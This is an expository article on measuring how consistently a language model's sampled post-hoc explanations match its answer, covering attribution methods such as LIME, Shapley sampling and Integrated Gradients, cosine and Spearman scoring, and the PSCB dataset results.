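# How much a language model's explanations of one answer vary: measuring feature attributions across repeated samples

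## Answers, explanations and what can vary between them

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text with likely next words. When people ask a model why it gave an answer, it will nearly always produce a reason. This reason is called a post-hoc explanation because the model writes it after the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, by contrast, the model writes out steps before it answers. Repeating the request for a post-hoc explanation will usually produce a different explanation of the same answer.

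Explanations of the same answer sometimes differ only in wording and sometimes in content. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model made by Meta. The model answered a multiple-choice question about sails by choosing option D, "windy". One explanation of that choice was that wind fills the sails, while another focused on calm seas. The researchers had estimated how strongly each word of the question influenced the answer, and "sails" and "windy" stood out. They then made the same estimate for each explanation and scored how well it matched the estimate for the answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The explanation about wind scored only 0.25, and the one about calm seas scored 0.08.

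The example comes from the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB), a dataset in which every model answer has five sampled explanations.

### Why the explanation changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and its temperature setting controls how random the draws are. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens, and close to zero the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

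Suppose, using invented numbers, that an explanation has reached the word "because", and the model gives "wind" a probability of 0.6, "calm" 0.3 and "boats" 0.1. At temperature 0.7, the value Admoni and colleagues used, these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. They also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 90 percent. That removes "boats" and leaves "wind" with 0.73 and "calm" with 0.27. Roughly one explanation in four would therefore continue with "calm", and that word would affect the rest of the explanation because every token depends on the ones before it.

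The answer stays fixed throughout. In PSCB, the prompt for an explanation repeats the question and the options, inserts the model's answer and ends with a request to explain the choice briefly. The answer is then part of the prompt text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue on similar grounds that a model lacks access to the internal processes behind its outputs. It generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, they argue, with no extra information about how the answer came about. If they are right, the procedure does not guarantee a good match between answer and explanation, so the match needs to be checked.

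### Which input words an output rests on

Checking requires finding out which parts of the input mattered. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, usually each token, a score for how much it contributed to a given output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the example of the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", which a model classifies as negative. The simplest attribution method would be to hide "boring", run the model again and measure how far the probability of "negative" falls. A large fall gives "boring" a high score. The list of scores for all the input tokens is the output's attribution vector.

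*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), also describes methods other than hiding words. Some use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. Others fit a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input. Others use Shapley values, which come from game theory.

An explanation is also an output, so it can have its own attribution vector. The entry for "sails" measures how much the probability of that exact explanation drops when "sails" is removed from the input. The explanation "rests on" the word to the extent of this drop, which can be large even if the explanation never mentions the word and small even if it does.

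These scores are estimates, and one score per token cannot show that two tokens matter together. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking case where the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and the match between the two supports the verdict.

### What can vary

Repeating this kind of measurement can give a different result for several reasons, which are easy to confuse.

The explanation itself may have changed. Sampling produced a new text, which may depend on different input words, as with the wind and the calm seas. PSCB records this kind of variation, which is the main subject of what follows.

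A model can also generate its own list of important words, called self-reported features, without an attribution method. For example, it might output "boring" when prompted for what drove the verdict on the movie review. Because the list is generated text, it can change from one sample to the next, and it may not match the attribution scores.

The attribution scores may also change while the text stays exactly the same. Many methods hide randomly chosen sets of words because trying every combination would take too long. A second run with other random sets gives somewhat different scores, and this variation is called estimator noise. A related problem appears when the model's output varies between calls. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of attribution for financial language, checks for this by comparing each feature's rank in a single explanation with its rank after averaging over many.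 The ranks fluctuate, but *Shapley in Context* considers this acceptable because a strict order means little when scores are close together. For example, two words with scores of 0.31 and 0.30 can swap places after a very small change in either score.

Because of estimator noise, two explanations can receive different scores partly by chance. A single pair of scores, such as 0.25 and 0.08, isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is noise.

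### Faithfulness, plausibility and self-consistency

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the answer, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of this difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and thought it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be worse than a clumsy one, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

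Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical example to show that explanations can help people without being faithful to how a system works. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

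Self-consistency is narrower than faithfulness and, unlike it, can be measured. The self-consistency score is the similarity between an answer's attribution vector and the attribution vector of an explanation of that answer. It does not measure whether the answer is right or the explanation reads well.

The argument for the score is that a faithful explanation describes what produced the answer, so it should depend on the same words. If "sails" and "windy" produced the answer, an explanation that depends mostly on other words was probably produced some other way. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested an early version of this idea in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They worried that a large model trained both to answer and to explain could learn to do each well without sharing any information between the two. They hid the input tokens that mattered most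 for the answer, retrained the model and measured the effect on its explanations. Then they did the reverse, hiding the tokens that mattered most for the explanation and measuring the effect on the answers. Both times the damage was greater than when they hid tokens at random, which suggests that answers and explanations drew on common input. They presented this shared dependence as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

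Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because it measures which words mattered and not what the model did with them. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) stress this point in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. Suppose a model picked "windy" only because "sails" and "windy" often occur close together in its training text. It could still write a paragraph about air pressure on canvas, and if that paragraph depended on exactly the same two words, the agreement score would be high even though the explanation was false.

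The requirement itself is open to some doubt, at least in a strict form. Half of an honest explanation may be about why the other options are wrong, and the words of those options will then weigh more in the explanation than they did in the answer. A very low score is still a bad sign, but a middling score is harder to interpret.

### CC-SHAP, the first version of the score

The PSCB scores build directly on CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2024. Researchers had already proposed a number of "faithfulness tests", most of which edit the input or the reasoning and check whether the output changes as it should. Parcalabescu and Frank argued that these tests are misnamed because they look only at whether a model's outputs are consistent with each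 other. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They said that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency. When they ran the existing tests on one model (Llama 2 7B) and one task, the share of cases that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent depending on the test, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same thing.

CC-SHAP starts from Shapley values. The Shapley value of an input token, φ, is its average effect on the probability of an output token, taken over subsets of the other input tokens. With 20 input tokens there are about a million subsets, so the method samples just 41 of them at random. It then divides each token's value by the sum of the absolute values:

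r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|

Each input token now has a share between −1 and 1, negative if it made the output less likely. For an output of several tokens, the method averages the shares over all of them. This gives one list for the answer and one for the explanation, and CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two, a measure of whether they point in the same direction. If three input words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the answer, an explanation with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.98, while one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores 0.38. (These numbers are invented; on the three tasks in the paper's main results, average scores for post-hoc explanations ran from −0.19 to 0.25.)

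Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether measures of faithfulness give higher scores to more faithful explanations. For a question such as whether Rihanna is a singer, they made two altered versions of a model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no", but for different reasons, so an explanation that cites her work as a researcher is faithful only to the first. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would be right half the time. For post-hoc explanations, CC-SHAP did better than the two other measures they tested, but its success rate was between 0.47 and 0.56 in six of eight combinations of task and model. The other two rates were 0.90 and 0.35, both on an analogy task where the alterations seem to have worked least well. These results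 are weak support for treating a score as a measure of faithfulness, although most of the test explanations were constructed to fit the alterations and did not come from the models themselves.

Yeo and colleagues object to the Shapley values because deleting random words produces garbled inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, and its outputs on them may reveal little about how it handles normal text. Their alternative compares the answer and the explanation inside the model's layers. On one set of commonsense questions, two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, were equally accurate. CC-SHAP (multiplied by 100) gave them scores of 89 and 15, while the layer-based measure gave them 39 and 37. Both measures implement the same basic idea, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

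Researchers still use CC-SHAP. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), for example, applies it to models compressed to take up less memory. Its practical weakness is that it is slow. It needs about four minutes per example, and Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples per task. At about four minutes each, the roughly 116,000 explanations in PSCB would take a single machine more than 300 days.

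They noticed that explanations differ from run to run. They repeated their tests three times on 100 examples with seven models, and CC-SHAP hardly changed. They took this to mean that the input words contribute almost equally even when the texts differ, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the wind and the calm seas. Averaging may account for part of the conflict, since they report means over all the examples, and a mean can stay the same while individual scores vary widely. The choice of similarity measure matters too. Admoni and colleagues also found only small differences between explanations when they used cosine similarity, but found large ones when they compared the rank order of the words.

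## Sampling explanations and finding the words each one rests on

Measuring how much explanations vary requires several explanations of one answer, plus an attribution vector for the answer and for each explanation. PSCB is a convenient example because Admoni and colleagues published their prompts and settings. They got an answer from the model, kept it fixed, sampled five explanations of it, and estimated which words of the question the answer and each explanation depended on. Some seemingly minor settings affect how much variation the procedure finds.

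### Getting an answer and keeping it fixed

The questions came from four public multiple-choice datasets. ECQA (10,882 questions) and CODAH (2,776) test common sense, while ARC-Easy (5,197) and ARC-Challenge (2,590) contain school science questions. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, answered them. Each prompt contained a question, four or five options, and an instruction to respond only with the chosen option, so a typical response would be "D. windy".

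Short answers like this make the measurement easier. In a long answer to an open question, different sentences could depend on different words, and a single attribution vector would not show which sentence depended on which words.

The researchers put the model's answer into the prompt for all five explanations. If they had asked for a fresh answer each time, the model might have chosen "windy" three times and another option twice. The explanations would then differ partly because they were for different answers, and comparing all five with the attribution vector for "windy" would make no sense. How often a model changes its answer is also useful to know, but it needs a separate measurement. Wrong answers can stay in the data because they also depend on some words more than others, and their explanations may or may not depend on the same words.

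Counts of PSCB's size differ. In one version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues count over 23,000 answers and 116,000 explanations, while the larger totals are over 85,000 and 428,000. The four datasets contain 21,445 questions in total. Multiplying by two models and two attribution methods gives 85,780 answers, or 428,900 explanations at five per answer. The larger totals therefore probably count each answer twice, once per attribution method, which would leave about 43,000 distinct answers and 214,000 distinct explanations. The abstract of the conference paper, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026), fits this reading because it describes the dataset as covering several methods as well as several models. None of these calculations gives the smaller totals.

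### Sampling the explanations

The request for an explanation reads, "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly." Another sentence tells the model to rely only on the information in the question and the answer choices. This probably keeps explanations closer to the words of the question, since it discourages the model from bringing in outside facts. Removing that sentence, or the word "briefly", may change how much the explanations vary. The wording has to be the same for all five explanations, or the differences between them will partly reflect the prompts.

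Admoni and colleagues used temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, a limit of 400 tokens, and the random seeds 42 to 46, one for each explanation. A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, so running the same software with the same seed should reproduce the same text.

In the earlier invented example, these settings gave "wind" a 73 percent chance of following "because" and "calm" 27 percent. At temperature 0.2, the chance of "wind" would rise to 97 percent, and top-p would then exclude every other option. All five explanations would continue with "wind", so they would not differ at this word.

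The number of samples also matters. At a rate of 27 percent, two explanations have a 47 percent chance of including at least one "calm", five have a 79 percent chance, and ten have a 96 percent chance. Sampling more explanations therefore tends to increase the difference between the best and the worst, even when the model stays the same. Any reported gap applies only to a particular number of samples at a particular temperature.

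### The number that attribution explains

An attribution method explains a number, so the researcher first has to turn each text into one. For a one-token answer, the probability of the token would do. PSCB uses a version of this that works for texts of any length, the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens:

score(x, y) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here x is the input, y is the answer or explanation, and y_t is the t-th token of y. The probability of y is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which avoids extremely small numbers.

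For example, if a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 0.18 and the summed log-probability is −1.71. If hiding "sails" in the question lowers the middle token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the sum falls to −3.10. The drop of 1.39 comes entirely from the middle token.

For this calculation, Captum, the free software library that PSCB uses, feeds the existing explanation to the model one token at a time, records the probability of each token and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Because the model doesn't write anything new, the result shows how the damaged question affects the probability of this explanation, not what the model would have written instead.

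Other researchers combine the tokens differently. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, which shrinks the numbers for long texts but keeps the proportions between the input words the same. CC-SHAP makes a bigger change by rescaling the contributions to each output token before averaging them. An output word like "the", which hardly depends on the question, then counts as much as "wind", whereas in PSCB's sum the output tokens whose probabilities change most have the most influence.

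All of this requires access to the model's probabilities. Some commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude, don't provide them, according to Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, and others provide them only for the few most likely tokens. For models that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model generate a new output for each damaged input and measure how similar it is to the original output. They found that some of these text-only measures gave results close to those based on probabilities.

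### An example with three words

A small example makes the attribution methods easier to follow. Suppose only three words in the question matter, "sails", "windy" and "sea", and the fixed answer is "D. windy". The table shows invented log-probabilities of that answer for every combination of visible words.

| Visible words | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| none | −8 |
| sails | −7 |
| windy | −6 |
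| sea | −7 |
| sails, windy | −3 |
| sails, sea | −6 |
| windy, sea | −5 |
| all three | −2 |

"Sails" adds 1 on its own and "windy" adds 2, but together they add 5, because the connection between them supports the answer. "Sea" always adds 1.

Hiding one word at a time, as with "boring" in the movie review, is called feature ablation. Hiding "sails" lowers the log-probability from −2 to −5, so "sails" gets 3 points. "Windy" gets 4 and "sea" gets 1. These add up to 8, although showing all three words raised the log-probability by only 6. The extra 2 points come from counting the connection between "sails" and "windy" twice, once for each word. The methods below are meant to divide such shared effects more sensibly.

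### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the methods that fit a simple model around a single input. The simple model gives each word a fixed number of points and adds up those of the visible words.

Captum does this by tossing a coin for every token of the question. The token either stays or gives way to a filler, and the language model then scores the fixed text with the damaged question as its input. PSCB repeats this 500 times for each answer and each explanation. Captum weights the results, so that damaged questions closer to the original count for more, and looks for the points that best predict all 500 scores. In symbols, it chooses a constant b and points w to minimise

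Σ π(z) · (f(z) − b − w·z)² + λ Σ |w_j|

where z records which tokens are visible, f(z) is the log-probability of the text, and π(z) is the weight. The last term is a penalty that pushes small scores to exactly zero. The points w are the attribution vector.

On the three-word example, with all eight combinations, equal weights and no penalty, the best fit gives "sails" 2 points, "windy" 3 and "sea" 1, with a constant of −8.5. Its predictions are wrong by 0.5 in every row of the table. No choice of points can do better, because adding up separate points for each word can't account for the extra effect two words have together. Giving more weight to the fuller versions of the question would raise the scores of "sails" and "windy" slightly.

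Even a simple fit can show that a classifier relies on words unrelated to its task. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The words behind its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

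A real question is harder to sample than three words. One with 60 tokens has more than a billion billion combinations, of which LIME tries 500. Because a coin toss decides whether each token is removed, nearly every damaged version would lose between 22 and 38 tokens, so the simple model learns mostly from questions with about half the text missing. The original LIME varied how much it removed, so some of its samples stayed close to the full text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues go further and limit how many pieces can be removed at once. They also found that five or ten samples per piece can be enough. PSCB's 500 samples would give a 60-token question about eight per token, while Captum's default of 25 would give it less than one for every two tokens.

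The penalty can affect answers and explanations differently, because removing words usually changes the summed log-probability of a long explanation more than that of a three-token answer. With Captum's default settings, the penalty is equally strong for both, so it tends to set more of the answer's small scores to zero. Many zeros create many ties, which matter when the next step compares the rank order of the words.

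### Shapley sampling

To compute Shapley values, we hide all the words, reveal them one at a time in some order, and credit each word with how much it raises the log-probability. In the order "sails", "windy", "sea", the log-probability goes from −8 to −7, −3 and −2, so the credits are 1, 4 and 1. In the order "windy", "sails", "sea", "sails" gets 3 and "windy" only 2, because whichever of the two comes later gets the credit for their connection. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Here the values are 2 for "sails", 3 for "windy" and 1 for "sea", which add up to exactly 6, the total rise in log-probability.

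A 60-token text has far too many token orders to try them all, so Shapley sampling averages over a random sample of them. Each order takes about one model call per token, so the 500 calls that PSCB uses for one LIME run would cover about eight orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) connected the two approaches in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their Kernel SHAP fits a simple model, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the result approximates Shapley values. Admoni and colleagues used Kernel SHAP as an additional check. Both LIME and Shapley sampling rely on random choices, so their scores contain estimator noise.

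### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which does not hide words at random, as an improvement on plain gradients. Plain gradients can miss the words that matter most. If a model already gives "windy" a probability close to 1, tiny changes to the question barely change it, so all the gradients are close to zero, including those for the words that made the probability so high.

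The remedy is to follow the model from a blank input to the real one. Language models convert every token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and these numbers can change gradually even though words can't. The method starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_j dα

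Here j indexes the numbers in a token's embedding, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. PSCB uses Layer Integrated Gradients on the model's embedding layer and approximates the integral with a sum over 25 steps.

In the three-word example, each word has an imaginary dial that goes from 0 to 1. Turning up "sails" has an effect of 1 when "windy" is at 0 and 3 when "windy" is at 1. As all the dials turn together, this effect averages 2, so "sails" gets 2. "Windy" gets 3 and "sea" gets 1, the same as before.

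PSCB's 25 steps are near the low end of the 20 to 300 that *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites for getting within 5 percent of the exact integral. Researchers can check whether 25 is enough, because the exact scores must add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, which is 6 in the example. If the scores for a real question add up to something very different from the difference for that question, there were too few steps. A harder problem is that the points along the line don't correspond to any words. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a straight line fits the embeddings of separate words poorly, and that researchers have developed variants for language models.

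All three methods agree on this example because it is so simple. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree. Their function returns the smaller of two numbers, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients raises both numbers in proportion, so the first is always the smaller and gets all the credit. Shapley values change one number at a time, and the output rises only once both have changed. Each number is the last to change in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

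There is no correct attribution vector to check the results against, so a researcher should choose the attribution method before seeing any scores and use the same one for the answer and all its explanations.

### What replaces a hidden word

Every method must replace a missing word with something, and the scores depend on that choice. PSCB's LIME runs use a padding token, a filler that normally makes texts equally long. Admoni and colleagues had to add this token to the models, which suggests that the models had learned nothing about it in training. Yeo and colleagues' objection to garbled inputs therefore applies here too.

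Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text more natural but changes what the score means. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ask why a model predicts that his interests include golf. They recommend replacing the city with another, such as Seattle. The score then measures how much Palm Coast matters compared with other cities, rather than with no city. They also treat "Palm Coast" as one unit, because hiding only "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist. In their results, "Palm Coast" contributed 1.08 to golfing and "lawyer" 0.76, while "Dave" counted in favour of golfing (0.47) and against cooking (−0.45).

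Multiple-choice questions rarely have such obvious substitutes, and finding them for 21,445 questions would take a lot of work. A padding token is at least the same for every question. Because it is used for both the answer and the explanations, some of the distortion may affect both vectors alike and could make them look more similar than they should.

Some tokens should never be hidden during the measurement. The chat format of Llama models includes markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn, which have nothing to do with sails or wind. Admoni and colleagues never hide these markers and leave them out of the comparison. They list punctuation among the excluded tokens in the main text but state in an appendix that the main experiments kept it, so anyone repeating the measurement would have to try both. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also exclude the fixed wording of the prompt,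 which they consider usually irrelevant to what the user wants to know.

### What it costs

Each question in PSCB needs six LIME runs, one for the answer and five for the explanations. Each run uses 500 damaged inputs, so the model scores 3,000 texts per question. For about 43,000 distinct answers, the total is roughly 129 million texts, which explains why the researchers used Nvidia's A100 data-center chips and fairly small models.

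They rejected CC-SHAP as too slow because it took more than four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank needed 6 to 36 hours to run CC-SHAP and the older tests for one model on one task.

Integrated Gradients takes more computation than LIME for a 60-token explanation. LIME scores 500 samples, while Integrated Gradients takes 25 steps, which Captum repeats for every token of the output. That makes 1,500 gradient calculations, each of which is more work than scoring a text. But Integrated Gradients also shows which words of the question affected which words of the explanation, whereas Captum's LIME gives only one score per input token for the explanation as a whole.

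Researchers can save time by hiding phrases or sentences instead of single tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large pieces and split only the most important ones, which helps most with long documents. Captum can also score a whole explanation in one pass instead of token by token. According to its documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes*, this is faster but may change the probabilities slightly, so researchers should use the same procedure for the answer and all its explanations.

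### Mistakes that spoil the measurement

Even when the prompt fixes the answer, an explanation may support a different option, especially if the answer was wrong. Its attribution vector will then probably differ from the answer's because the two support different options, so it is better to mark such cases than to mix them with the rest.

Explanations cut off by the token limit can distort the score in a way that is harder to notice. Many explanations start with the chosen option and then reject the others. If the limit cuts off the rejections, the words of the rejected options lose most of their influence on the score, and the explanation may look closer to the answer than the full text would have. PSCB's limit of 400 tokens is plenty for a brief explanation, but a limit of 50 might not be. The simplest check is whether the model ended the text itself.

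The explanation prompt also contains words that the answer prompt lacks, such as the line with the selected answer. The two vectors can therefore be compared only over the tokens they share, which must line up exactly. The selected answer, "windy", now appears both in the list of options and in the added line. If the software hides only one occurrence, the other is still in the model's input, and the word will seem less important to the explanation than it is.

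If the researcher forgets to supply the text of an explanation, Captum has the model generate one, up to 25 tokens long and without random sampling, and computes attributions for that text instead. All five attribution vectors would then describe the same short text. They would still differ a little because of LIME's randomness, so the researcher could easily mistake the error for a finding that the explanations rest on nearly the same words.

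Captum also has two settings with the same name for tokens to skip. One applies to the question and keeps formatting markers in place. The other removes tokens from the answer or explanation, including any start marker the software adds when tokenizing the text. If the second setting is empty, that marker can end up in the middle of the scored text, where the model gives it a low probability, and its log-probability is added to the total.

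## Scoring the explanations and reporting the gap

The answer and each of its explanations now have an attribution vector. Admoni and colleagues use cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation to compare each explanation's vector with the answer's. The two measures often give conflicting results, even in simple cases.

### Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation

The table shows invented attribution scores for five words of a question. One column is for the answer "windy", and the others are for two explanations of it.

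| Word | Answer | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| windy | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| sails | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| sea | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| calm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| boat | 0.1 | 0.4 | −9.0 |

Cosine similarity multiplies the two scores of each word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, e) = Σ a_j e_j / (√Σ a_j² × √Σ e_j²)

For explanation A, the products add up to 81.2 and each vector has a length of √81.3, so the cosine is 81.2 / 81.3, or 0.999. "Windy" contributes 81 of the 81.2, so the other four words barely affect the cosine. Doubling all of an explanation's scores would not change its cosine, which is useful because a long explanation usually has much larger attribution scores than a three-token answer.

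Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares their order. It gives the lowest score rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on. From "windy" down to "boat", the ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for the answer and 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 for explanation A. The differences d are 0, 3, 1, −1 and −3, and their squares add up to 20. With m words, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

which gives 1 − 120/120 = 0. Explanation A is therefore a nearly perfect match by cosine and no match at all by Spearman.

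Explanation B, by contrast, ranks the words in the same order as the answer does, so its Spearman correlation is 1. But its cosine is only 0.04, because its one score of large magnitude is for "boat" and the answer's is for "windy".

Cosine seems more sensible in both cases, since A and the answer rest almost entirely on "windy", while B rests mostly on "boat". But the example suits cosine because one score is much larger than the others. If that score were an artefact of the attribution method, it would still determine the cosine almost by itself, whereas Spearman would use only its rank.

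The Spearman formula above is exact only when no two scores in a vector are equal. LIME's penalty can set many small scores to exactly zero. Admoni and colleagues give tied tokens their average rank, but this doesn't fully correct the error. If half of the answer's scores are zero and the explanation's scores are unrelated to them, the formula gives about 0.06 on average instead of 0. If four fifths are zero, it gives about 0.26. Most statistics software avoids this error by computing an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, and anyone repeating the measurement should do the same.

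### The scores in PSCB

For each question, Admoni and colleagues took the worst, mean and best of the five explanations' scores, then averaged each over all the questions in a dataset. The table shows their results with LIME. Scores in the table and from here on are multiplied by 100. The last column is the best-worst gap, the difference between the best and worst Spearman scores.

| Dataset | Llama model | Cosine (worst / mean / best) | Spearman (worst / mean / best) | Spearman gap |
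|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 3.1 8B | 7.70 / 8.18 / 8.67 | 5.07 / 18.47 / 31.76 | 26.69 |
| ECQA | 3.2 3B | 1.30 / 1.65 / 1.99 | 9.75 / 22.28 / 34.64 | 24.89 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.1 8B | 13.31 / 14.16 / 15.02 | −1.06 / 12.44 / 25.77 | 26.83 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.2 3B | 5.32 / 5.86 / 6.41 | 7.26 / 19.68 / 31.98 | 24.72 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.1 8B | 15.09 / 16.07 / 17.08 | −1.82 / 11.48 / 24.73 | 26.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 3B | 7.67 / 8.29 / 8.93 | 5.94 / 18.44 / 30.89 | 24.95 |
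| CODAH | 3.1 8B | 12.87 / 13.68 / 14.52 | 7.11 / 19.97 / 32.66 | 25.55 |
| CODAH | 3.2 3B | 7.49 / 8.06 / 8.64 | 6.82 / 19.39 / 31.95 | 25.13 |

On ECQA, the 8B model has a Spearman gap of almost 27 points and a cosine gap of less than one. The explanations about wind and calm seas scored 25 and 8. Their gap of 17 points is smaller than the average of 25 for the same model and dataset, so the example isn't extreme.

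The 8B model's worst explanations have an average Spearman score slightly below zero on both ARC datasets, so on average the order of the words in these explanations is essentially unrelated to their order in the answer. Even the best explanations score far below 100.

Which model is more self-consistent also depends on the measure, so it makes little sense to compare models without naming the one used. The 8B model does better by cosine on all four datasets, but the 3B model does better by Spearman on three of them. For the 8B model, ARC-Challenge has the highest average cosine of the four datasets but the lowest average Spearman correlation.

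The Spearman gap, however, is about the same everywhere, between 24.7 and 26.8 points. Admoni and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Its Spearman scores on ECQA went from 10.8 to 37.0, a gap of 26.2.

Changing the attribution method makes a much bigger difference. On the ECQA test questions, the 8B model's worst, mean and best Spearman scores were 5.00, 18.22 and 31.30 with LIME, but 34.71, 42.52 and 49.87 with Integrated Gradients. The average worst score with Integrated Gradients is higher than the average best score with LIME, and the gap between worst and best shrinks from about 26 points to about 15. Integrated Gradients doesn't sample at random, so less estimator noise may partly explain this, but the methods differ in other ways too.

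### Correct and incorrect answers score alike

Admoni and colleagues found that explanations of wrong answers did not score consistently lower than explanations of correct ones, so their results give no reason to treat a low score as a warning that an answer is wrong. With the 8B model on ECQA, the average Spearman score was 18.6 when the answer was correct and 18.2 when it was incorrect. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the difference ranged from 0.5 points in favour of correct answers to 1.1 points in favour of incorrect ones. Cosine differences were about as small and also occurred in both directions.

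The score is about the same for right and wrong answers, which fits its definition, since the definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Admoni and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is a separate property from accuracy. But the result is weak evidence that the score measures self-consistency, because a score that was mostly noise would also be about the same for both.

In practice, a high score is no reason to trust an answer.

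### The gap depends on the number of explanations

The gap of 26.7 points is for five explanations per question, and it would probably be wider with more.

To estimate how much wider, researchers can use a method from factories, which measure a few items from each batch to find out how much the items vary. The method uses a constant, d2, for how large the range, the highest value minus the lowest, should be on average. SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of software documentation, defines d2 as the expected range of independent values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The values of d2 in the table come from the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. The last column estimates what the 8B model's gap on ECQA would be with other numbers of explanations, and is not a result from PSCB.

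| Explanations per question (k) | Expected range, in standard deviations | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 27 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 35 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 43 |

Dividing the observed gap of 26.69 by 2.326 gives an estimated standard deviation of about 11.5 points among explanations of the same answer. Multiplying that by 3.078 gives an estimated gap of about 35 points for ten explanations. The average best score would rise from about 32 to 36, and the average worst would fall from 5 to about 1.

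These figures assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. In the published averages, the worst score is 13.4 points below the mean and the best is 13.3 above. This symmetry is consistent with a normal distribution, but also with other symmetrical ones. If the scores were spread evenly between two limits, for example, the gap for ten explanations would be about 33 points instead of 35. The estimate for 20 explanations is less certain, because it depends more on rare, extreme scores that a sample of five seldom includes.

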